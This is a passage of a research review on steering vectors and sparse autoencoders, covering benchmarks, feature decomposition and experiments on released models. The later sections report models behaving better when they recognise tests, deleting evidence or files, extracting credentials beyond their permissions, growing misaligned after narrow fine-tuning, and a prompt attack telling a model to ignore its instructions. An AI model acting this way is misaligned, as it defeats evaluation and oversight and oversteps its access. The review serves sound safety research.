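Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models and was 0.76 overall, which accounts for a little over half of the variance. The overall correlation was 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets, and also after controlling for differences between layers. Agreement correlated with steerability almost as strongly. All the tests used multiple-choice answers, and Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't check whether steering made longer texts less fluent.

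In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. But they measured separation by the size of the average difference between the two groups of examples, without dividing by the variation within each group. They also scored how strongly the steered model showed each trait, not how much steering had changed it, so a trait the model shows without steering would score well even if the vector had no effect.

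High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that steering will work either. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a probe separated the groups with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect. A probe can use any direction that divides the groups, however small the gap between them is compared with the rest of the variation. A better predictor was the accuracy of the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers. For 24 concepts with one-word answers, its peak accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both the accuracy and the steering effect are close to zero. Without these, it was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026)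 describes the opposite case, in which function vectors steer a model even though the logit lens doesn't recover the answer.

These predictors help people choose which behaviours to steer and at which layer. But they describe whole sets of examples, so they can't identify the individual inputs on which a vector will backfire.

### A test with a known direction

In a real model, nobody knows the true direction for a behaviour, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial representations:

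h = αd₀ + β₁d₁ + … + βₘdₘ

The positive and negative examples differ in how α is distributed, and the steering vector is meant to recover the direction d₀. The other components act as noise, with k of them active at a time. The cosine between the steering vector and d₀ had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only −0.33 with k and almost none with the largest overlap between components. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this as evidence that the ratio predicts steerability because it indicates how well the vector recovers d₀.

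The high correlation follows largely from the way averaging works. If the noise coefficients average zero, using n examples in each group divides the noise variance in the vector by n. As long as the noise is spread over many dimensions, this gives roughly

cos²(v, d₀) ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

With 100 examples, a ratio of 0.1 gives a cosine of about 0.95, and a ratio of 0.02 gives about 0.71.

Real examples can also differ systematically in something other than the behaviour. Suppose each positive example has one more unit of the behaviour component d₀ than the negative examples, and one more unit of an orthogonal component d₁, such as formal language. The steering vector is then d₀ + d₁. The extra component doubles the signal-to-noise ratio but lowers the cosine with d₀ from 1 to 0.71. Clear separation therefore shows that the two groups differ consistently, but not that they differ only in the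 behaviour.

### Why an autoencoder misreads a steering vector

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why passing a steering vector through an SAE's encoder gives misleading results about what else the vector contains. They used a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, built from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B.

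Four of the five features that the corrigibility steering vector activated most strongly were also among the top five for a vector of zeros. The strongest had a coefficient of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, so its activation provides almost no information about corrigibility.

The cause is the encoder's offsets. Ordinary representations all share some content regardless of the text, and the encoder learns offsets that cancel it. Subtracting one representation from another removes the shared content, but the encoder still adds its offsets. Scaling the vector to the length of an ordinary representation doesn't restore that content.

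A second problem is that the encoder sets negative results to zero, but a component's contribution to a difference can be negative. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative prompts than on the positive ones.

Both problems appear in a small example. Let d₁ and d₂ be orthogonal directions of length one, and let the two texts have the representations

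positive: −10d₁ + d₂

negative: −10d₁ + 4d₂

The −10d₁ is present in every text, so the first feature has an offset of 10. The other two features have no offset, and the third has a cosine of −0.8 with d₂ and is orthogonal to d₁. Each encoder vector equals the feature's direction. The steering vector is −3d₂, and the encoder gives these coefficients:

| Feature | Positive text | Negative text | True change | Encoder applied to the steering vector |
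|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

The encoder misses the only feature that changed and activates two that were inactive in both texts. Mayne and colleagues found a real counterpart to the third feature. This counterpart was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but the steering vector activated it because its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with that of a feature that was strongly active on the negative prompts.

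They propose decomposing the positive and negative representations separately and then subtracting the coefficients. The common offset b cancels, which leaves

v = Δa₁d₁ + … + Δaₙdₙ + Δe

where Δ means the average over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones. This sum is exact and allows negative coefficients. But the reconstruction errors of both groups enter Δe, and what the dictionary misses may be important for steering.

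### The search for 950 concepts

Shukla's comparison, mentioned earlier, tested on a larger scale whether steering vectors contain the expected features. It covered 950 concepts, using four methods at each of five layers. In each of the 20 combinations of method and layer, the matching feature ranked in the top 20 for at most 0.4 per cent of the concepts, or about four. Choosing 20 features at random from a dictionary of 16,384 would include the matching one about 0.12 per cent of the time.

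The fault may lie in how the SAE was used. If an encoder's offsets dominate, every steering vector activates nearly the same features. A fixed list of 20 features can contain the right one for at most 20 of the 950 concepts, about 2 per cent, whatever the vectors contain. Shukla found that when vectors did align with features, most of those features concerned formatting and syntax. This could result from the offsets or from real differences in format between the examples. Decomposing the two groups of texts separately would help distinguish these explanations.

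Bad labels could also cause failures, as could the dictionary's size, which may have led it to split a concept into several features or miss it altogether. But occasional splitting or a few bad labels can't easily explain failure on nearly every concept, because a list of 20 features can include several related ones.

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) used a less strict test and got a more favourable result. It counted all the SAE features whose descriptions a language model judged relevant to a concept. In one example, adding a vector for "service" raised the share of relevant features from 4.41 to 15.91 per cent, although the text hardly changed. The vector apparently moved the representation towards the concept without matching any one feature. This example was an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

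Shukla's results for vectors trained by gradient descent are harder to attribute to the examples. These vectors had the largest effects on behaviour, but they were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts. One possible reason is that the feature that detects a concept in a text (an input feature) is often not the one that makes the model write about it (an output feature), as Arad and colleagues found. Another possible reason, based on the non-identifiability argument, is that several directions have similar effects.

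An effective steering vector may not represent the concept it is named after. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a set of directions, found in three models, that could turn wrong judgements about arithmetic into right ones. On new examples, a probe could read the model's own prediction from these directions perfectly but could identify the correct answer only at chance level, even though the directions had looked like a representation of arithmetic truth.

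The 950-concept test therefore counts against the assumption that a vector which produces a concept will match the SAE feature labelled with that concept. It is poor evidence that the vectors don't steer or that the dictionary is worthless.

### Removing irrelevant components

A dictionary that can't identify a steering vector may still help improve it. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) decompose the positive and negative representations separately, which avoids both problems that Mayne and colleagues found. They keep only the features whose average coefficients differ most between the two groups, add the reconstruction error back, and recompute the difference. This is the same as subtracting the small terms Δaᵢdᵢ from the original vector.

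Their main test used Llama-3.1-8B, an SAE with 131,072 features and 50 prompts per behaviour. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in the share of answers that show the desired behaviour:

| Behaviour | Original vector | 1,000 features kept | 2,000 kept | 5,000 kept | 10,000 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
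| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Short-sighted choices | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Average | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |

The best average gain is 3.6 points, or about two more answers out of 50. Zhao and colleagues compare the original vector with the best of the four settings for each behaviour. This favours their method, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. When they applied the same filter before training linear probes, the average fell from 17.3 points to between 12.3 and 16.3, depending on the setting.

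They also amplified the discarded features to test whether these do harm, and steering usually became less successful. This shows that the features do harm when amplified enough, but not that they did harm at their original strength.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, choose features by meaning instead. They start with a vector built from only 50 pairs of examples. GPT-4o-mini reads the labels of the features that contribute to it and judges which are relevant. Wang and colleagues subtract the irrelevant features and add others whose labels resemble the relevant ones. They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 50 open-ended questions per behaviour:

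| Behaviour | No steering | Original vector | Refined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| Corrigibility | 88% | 86% | 98% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Short-sighted choices | 24% | 34% | 44% |
| Survival instinct | 72% | 78% | 88% |

The gains are only four to seven answers per behaviour, but all five behaviours improved. Wang and colleagues tuned the number of added features and three weights separately for each behaviour, which gave the refined vector more chances to do well. The table also reports the combined effect of removing some features and adding others.

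They report that over 93.6 per cent of the features captured by the original vectors were irrelevant. This is a share of the number of features, however little each contributes, not of the vector's length. Their subtraction can also remove more of a feature than the vector contained, because it weights each irrelevant feature by its activity on the positive examples, not by the difference between the groups. For example, a punctuation feature with an average coefficient of 5 on positive examples and 4.9 on negative ones contributes only 0.1 to the original vector. Subtracting it with a weight based on 5 could push the representation away from punctuation.

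In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a small SAE on the differences between positive and negative representations, instead of using a general-purpose dictionary. They match each positive representation with a similar negative one, subtract, and learn 16 components from these differences, with about four active per difference. For example, a vector for medical text yielded parts for cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases.

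The researchers measured consistency by steering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 128 instructions, asking a language model to name the main concept that steering had added to each answer, and comparing these descriptions with one another. On the medical data, the average similarity between descriptions was 0.14 to 0.21 for the original vectors and 0.33 to 0.46 for their parts. The parts were also more consistent on average in three of the four tests with safety data. In the fourth, the original vector was already narrow and mostly produced text about cyberattacks.

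Some of this improvement comes from selection, since Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only two to seven parts per vector after language models judged the parts' relevance and accuracy. Applying the same selection to randomly chosen differences also improved consistency, though usually by less. Narrower vectors also tend to score higher on this measure. For example, a good vector for medicine might bring up drugs in one answer and surgery in another, and would score lower than a vector that always brings up drugs.

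An experiment provides more direct evidence that the parts matter. One part seemed to counteract the whole vector's intended effect. Removing it strengthened that effect at the earlier of two layers in both models, but made little difference at the later one.

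## Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Most of the experiments described so far compared a steered model with the unsteered one, or one steering vector with another. But someone who wants a model to bring up a topic can also ask it to in the prompt, or fine-tune it by training its weights further on examples. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with both alternatives for 500 concepts, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

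### How AxBench scores an answer

The model answers everyday instructions while each method tries to work an unrelated concept into the answer. Another language model acts as the judge and gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things:

- *Concept* (C): how well the answer incorporates the concept.
- *Instruction* (I): how well the answer relates to the instruction.
- *Fluency* (F): how fluent the answer is.

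The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, so is the score. In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen, who use the same scoring, turned up a feature for China and asked the model about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended the sights of Beijing. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so its score was 0, although the ordinary average of these ratings is 1. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for the instruction, so its score was the harmonic mean, 3/(½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5.

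Because the ratings are whole numbers, an answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The lowest score above 0 is 1, so the share of answers that scored above 0 cannot be larger than the average. If the average is 0.2, at most 20 per cent of the answers scored above 0.

In AxBench, Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept and steering method, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. The scores therefore measure each component at roughly its best strength and don't show whether the effect grows in proportion to the strength.

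### SAE features against the alternatives

The 500 concepts for each layer are labels of SAE features, so each concept has a feature that supposedly represents it. For the trained methods, a language model wrote example answers that included each concept. The prompting method put an instruction to include the concept, also written by a language model, before the user's request.

The table gives steering scores averaged over two layers in each model. It also shows how well some of the methods detect a concept in a text, measured as the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it (0.5 is chance).

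| Method | Steering score | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edit of the prompt's representations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
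| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Steering vector trained at a fixed strength | 0.026 | 0.912 |

At least five in six answers steered with SAE features must have scored 0. At least one in ten prompted answers also scored 0, but prompting's score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to almost 1.1 in the larger one. SAE features scored equally low in both models.

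Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are partly to blame, since automatic labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The detection score of 0.695 supports this, because a feature that represented its label should detect it far better. But when the researchers used examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose to 0.917 while the steering score stayed about the same. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly and steered even worse. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the directions that detect a concept often differ from those that make the model write about it.

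### Better-trained steering vectors

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the low scores in the last row of the table to training the fixed vector at a strength of 1 and changing the strength only afterwards. Adding one fixed vector could therefore compete with fine-tuning if the vector were trained differently.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead drew the steering strength at random during training and searched for good training settings. The score rose from 0.072 to 0.663 at layer 10 of the smaller Gemma 2 model and from 0.024 to 0.788 at layer 20 of the larger one.

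They then changed the training goal as well. Each training example pairs an answer that contains the concept with an ordinary answer to the same instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second when the vector is added, and less likely when the vector's direction is removed from the representation. This raised the two scores to 0.756 and 0.892.

Bao and colleagues train the strength together with the direction, so nobody has to choose a strength for each concept afterwards. They also edit only four tokens, the first two and last two of the prompt. These edits affect the model's later tokens through attention.

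| Model | Prompting | Trained vector, every token | Trained vector, four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 | 0.947 | 1.102 |

The scores for the two Gemma 3 models come from a revised set of 100 concepts and longer answers, so they are not comparable with those in the first two rows. Scores also depend on the layer. At later layers of the Gemma 2 models, Wu, Yu and colleagues' vectors scored 0.606 and 0.624, well below prompting.

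These vectors are a useful baseline for SAE features because both methods make the same edit, h′ = h + m v. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the SAE features in AxBench scored 0.191 and the best of these vectors scored 0.905. Adding a fixed vector can therefore work much better than the SAE results suggest, and the SAE features' low score is mainly due to the choice of vector. The comparison is uneven, however, because training optimises each vector directly for the text it should produce, using 72 pairs of answers, whereas the SAE loss has no term for the text the model produces.

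A fixed vector beat LoRA in the larger models. LoRA's change to the computation, unlike a fixed vector's, depends on the input, so in principle it could adapt to the context. With the same training objective, the vector scored 0.892 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, against 0.631 for LoRA, and 1.269 in Gemma-3-27B, against 0.982. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a longer search for training settings might have helped LoRA.

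### Damage that the score misses

The instruction rating asks whether an answer relates to the instruction, not whether it is correct. Bao and colleagues therefore tested steered models on school mathematics problems, averaging over 50 concepts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Unsteered | Prompting | Trained vector, every token | Trained vector, four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
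| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0 | 61.0 | 5.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0 | 88.6 | 4.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.9 | 79.2 |

When added at every token, vectors with some of the best AxBench scores almost eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic. Prompting also lowered accuracy, so some loss may be unavoidable when a model has to bring up an unrelated topic while calculating. But prompting lowered Qwen's accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, compared with 90 for the vector. These vectors are therefore not selective by the standards set out at the start.

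Editing only four tokens reduced the damage but made steering less dependable when the prompt was long. On the mathematics problems, whose prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, the four-token vectors had steering scores of 0.39 and 0.58 in the two Gemma models, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for vectors added at every token. In Qwen, the four-token vectors scored higher, at 1.08 compared with 0.90. Prompting had the highest steering score in all three models.

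### Features labelled from forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because of the features and labels it used. They labelled features with the tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums about subjects from cooking to law.

For each post, Jørgensen and Hansen calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They compared these predictions with the real tags, using a measure of agreement that heavily penalised features that were also active on posts without the tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with very low output scores (which measure whether a feature promotes its own words), and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

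They steered at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. With the tags from several forums, average scores were close to the LoRA scores of around 0.6 that Wu, Arora and colleagues had reported for this model. Prompting still did better. A random sample of 100 features with their original labels scored about as low as in AxBench, so the improvement doesn't come from a more lenient judge.

Several things changed between the two studies:

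| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A language model's descriptions of features | Forum users' tags |
| Features | A sample from the dictionary | The 50 that best match a tag |
| Choice of strength | Best of 14, using 5 instructions | Best of 20, using 15 instructions |
| Concepts | Often narrow or tied to particular tokens | Common topics |
| Active components per token | More | About 10 |

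Only the last row shows a change to the decomposition itself, and that change made little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the experiment with less sparse SAEs and got similar results.

The new labels do not change the component vectors. If a feature scores higher under a better label, the component could already be used for steering and the old label described its effect badly. The concept ratings support this explanation, because the gap between features and prompting nearly closed with the new labels. This also suggests that most of the remaining gap in the overall score comes from lower ratings for fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and consider it better suited to research than to products.

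Choosing the features changes which components the average covers. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their chosen features steered better than random ones even with the original labels. Some of the gain must therefore come from picking good components, and that part is not evidence about the many thousands left out. Selecting features by output score may have had a similar effect in Arad and colleagues' work. Bao and colleagues list their score for layer 20 of the same model as 0.546, though the earlier comparison showed that selection was not the only reason for the rise.

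The simpler concepts made the task easier for every method, and the prompting score rose too. The steering strength probably matters less than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu, Arora and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. The newer study did use more instructions to choose the strength, which should make the choice less noisy.

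Even a score of 0.6 means that at least four answers in ten scored 0. Some of those zeros may be the judge's mistakes. Steering with one feature, labelled as ornithology, turned a history of Walt Disney into the life of a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows, yet the judge gave the text 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also couldn't get the method to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with public SAEs.

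### Interpretable dictionaries and useful ones

If labels explain so much of the difference, SAEs whose features are easier to label might be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs, using five designs at six levels of sparsity for each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B).

A language model described a feature of the SAE from examples and then predicted which other texts would activate it. The SAE's interpretability score was the average accuracy of these predictions. Its steering score came from applying the AxBench procedure to 100 of its features.

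Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. This means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. Interpretability therefore helps only a little in choosing between two SAEs. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active components per token. For SAEs with 520 or more, the correlations were slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

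Wang, Hu and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, in either direction. Keeping the features with the largest changes gave these steering scores:

| Features | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
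| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method has an advantage in this comparison because Wang, Hu and colleagues tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. Even so, at least 60 per cent of answers scored 0 in every model.

They report that after this selection the correlation between interpretability and steering disappears (−0.069), and conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. But they correlate interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not with its score after selection. Suppose selection doubles the scores of two SAEs, from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.4. Both gain 100 per cent, so interpretability can't predict the gain, but if the second SAE is the more interpretable one, it still steers better. The result shows that more interpretable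 SAEs don't benefit more from selection, but interpretability may still matter for how well they steer afterwards.

Both correlations also compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE are better for steering, which is what a researcher who has already chosen an SAE needs to know.

### Steering with neurons

Steering with the model's own neurons is another test of whether components are useful. Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that steering with selected neurons works about as well as trained methods. They chose the neurons with an AI agent or a simple similarity search, based on what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output, without training anything or using labelled examples.

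The labels on AxBench's features, by contrast, often failed even to predict when a feature was active. The same kinds of neurons were less impressive as detectors. They usually found harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

This result makes it harder to blame the low SAE scores on additive components in general, because a neuron's vector is a component of an exact decomposition and nobody optimised it for steering. However, Shone and Dunlap, like Jørgensen and Hansen, picked promising components. Their result shows that people can find useful neurons, but not that a typical neuron would steer well or that a chosen one has the same effect in every context.

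### High scores and predictable effects

A benchmark average combines how well a method works with how consistently. Suppose one component scores 1 on every answer and another scores 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 1, but only the first is reliable. A prompt that scores 2 on 60 per cent of answers and 0 on the other 40 per cent averages 1.2, so it ranks above both components even though the first never scores 0.

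Averages over many concepts can also hide differences between them. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applied AxBench's scoring to the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks kinds of thinking from remembering facts to creating something new. Its method scored 1.399 for "evaluate" and 0.950 for "understand", but less than 0.51 for "remember", which required the model to stop its usual elaboration.

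Losing to prompting is also weak evidence that a component is unpredictable. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, developers spend months training these models to follow instructions, and prompting relies on that ability. A component could have the same modest effect in every text and still lose. Conversely, a trained vector could beat prompting on average and still make the concept less likely in some contexts, which an average over ten instructions per concept wouldn't reveal. To test whether a component is predictable, researchers would need to publish the spread of its scores, along with its effects at other strengths and in combination with other edits.

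Prompting has weaknesses of its own when users work against it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about the form of an answer, which the model was supposed to avoid following. They suppressed each behaviour either with a written instruction or by steering with a negative strength, while the user's message told the model to ignore its instructions. A higher score means better suppression, again combined with fluency and relevance:

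| Model | Instruction before the user's message | Instruction after it | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

Without such attacks, and with a different set of concepts, prompting had suppressed concepts better than the vectors in both models, scoring about 1.3 against 1.0. The attacks worked better on larger models, probably because these follow instructions better, including the user's instruction to ignore the earlier one. A steering vector isn't part of the text, so the user can't tell the model to disregard it. But the vector's advantage depends on the attack. When the user's message instead contained many examples of the forbidden behaviour, the vector did much better than an instruction placed before the message but only about as well as one placed after it.

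## Use on released models

Developers edit components of their own models either as an experiment or as a standing control. In an experiment, they make an edit to learn what causes a behaviour, then discard the edited model. A rough effect can be enough to identify the cause if similar edits to unrelated components don't have the same effect. A standing control stays active while the public uses the model and has to work with whatever users write, so all five tests matter. Most published edits to commercial models have been experiments, though the brief Golden Gate Claude demonstration was an exception.

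### Suppressing awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to do things like delete evidence of its own misconduct, it never did, but in over 80 per cent of them its output mentioned that it might be in a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes an experiment on whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour.

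The researchers picked 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four were contrastive vectors, each built from a single pair of prompts. One pair contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation.

They then subtracted each direction at every token. All 14 edits made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour was 5 per cent of scenarios or less for most directions, and at most 8 to 9 per cent. Subtracting ten randomly chosen SAE features reduced the mentions by less and never led to a misaligned action.

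Random SAE features are a stricter control than random directions, but they matched only the other SAE features in length. The contrastive vectors had no standard length, so some may have had larger effects because they were longer. The researchers also tuned the steering strengths by trial and error to get the largest effects that didn't garble the text.

Anthropic raises two further doubts. The first is that a direction might combine awareness of a test with ethical behaviour, so subtracting it would remove both. The prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, and the texts that activate the features don't suggest it either, but activating texts are a poor guide to a feature's effects. The second is that the edit may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the edited model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, whereas unedited models that misbehave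 in these scenarios usually do discuss it.

The effect also depended on the scenario. The edits produced at most a few misaligned actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in a test involving financial crimes. Without any edit, the features' activations only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Even with the most effective edits, the model misbehaved less often than the unedited Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original scenarios.

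### The same experiment on later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, using contrastive vectors alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced a different control, vectors built from pairs of neutral sentences about, for example, a train arriving at or leaving a station. Anthropic used the same control for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The table compares results from automated audits, in which another model puts the tested model through simulated situations:

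| Model | Directions suppressed | Increase in misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 SAE features, 4 contrastive vectors | Several kinds of misbehaviour for at least two directions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 contrastive vectors | Moderate for one, much smaller for the others |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 contrastive vectors | Moderate for all three |

In the two later models, the increase was mostly in cooperation with harmful requests. *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) reports that suppressing awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.7 also increased deception. The same kind of edit can therefore expose different behaviour in different models.

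Suppression is also incomplete. For Opus 4.6, the researchers used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe representations in words, to look for unstated awareness of being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response to a blackmail scenario and counted the response as aware if the oracle's description of any token mentioned a test. The edit nearly eliminated stated awareness, but unstated awareness remained fairly common.

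This measure can easily overcount. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2 per cent of tokens, with each error independent of the others, it would flag 64 per cent of responses from a model with no such awareness. If the remaining awareness is real, however, the edited model may still behave better than it would in real use, while side effects of the edit could make it behave worse. The measured rate of misbehaviour could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real use.

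Anthropic adds that the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested, and it might do this with real users too. If so, suppressing the check would remove a safeguard that also works outside tests.

### Turning up a feature for risk

An experiment on Mythos Preview shows how a feature's label can be correct and still mislead someone who wants to use the feature to control the model. In one session, an early version of the model lacked the credentials it needed and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active while it did this. One would expect the model to search for credentials less when the feature is turned down and more when it is turned up.

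Anthropic found that both edits reduced the search. Turning the feature down led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means, while turning it up often led the model to declare the task unsafe and refuse. The effect isn't proportional to the strength of the edit, since in some other sessions a moderate increase made misaligned actions more common and a larger one made them rarer. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has more influence at high strengths.

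Vectors for emotions had unexpected effects too. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and let the model continue. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while vectors for frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activations of the positive emotions. This makes it less likely that the steering results came only from pushing the model into an unnatural state.

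### Personas and broad misalignment

A vector for perfectionism is an example of a persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an automated way to build them. A language model takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions that bring it out. The researchers then build the vector from the contrasting answers in the usual way.

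In two open models, subtracting these vectors reduced traits that fine-tuning had introduced, but it could also lower general ability. Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning preserved ability better. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Developers remove the vector after training, so the released model runs without steering and they can test it like any other model.

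In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI studied how fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared the activations of SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning, then steered with the features whose activations had changed most. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest influence. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer.

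The case for this feature is stronger than for most, because its change during fine-tuning agrees with the effects of steering in both directions. However, further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, so a lasting repair didn't require steering.

### Descriptions in place of weighted sums

In 2026 Anthropic began to supplement SAE features with plain-language descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers have learned a lot from tools such as SAEs but still have to interpret their outputs. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describes two language models trained together. The first turns a representation h into a text z, and the second turns z back into a representation ĥ. Training makes ‖h − ĥ‖² small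 on average. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

In this method, an explanation is still judged by how well it rebuilds h, but it is a text instead of a weighted sum over a fixed dictionary. A text can express how concepts relate. For the film review, it could be "the writer denies the film is good", where an SAE might list only "praise" and "negation". A text can also include concepts that are missing from the dictionary. While Mythos Preview was deleting a test file, descriptions of its representations repeatedly mentioned a grader. Anthropic found no SAE feature for this and suspects that the dictionary was too small.

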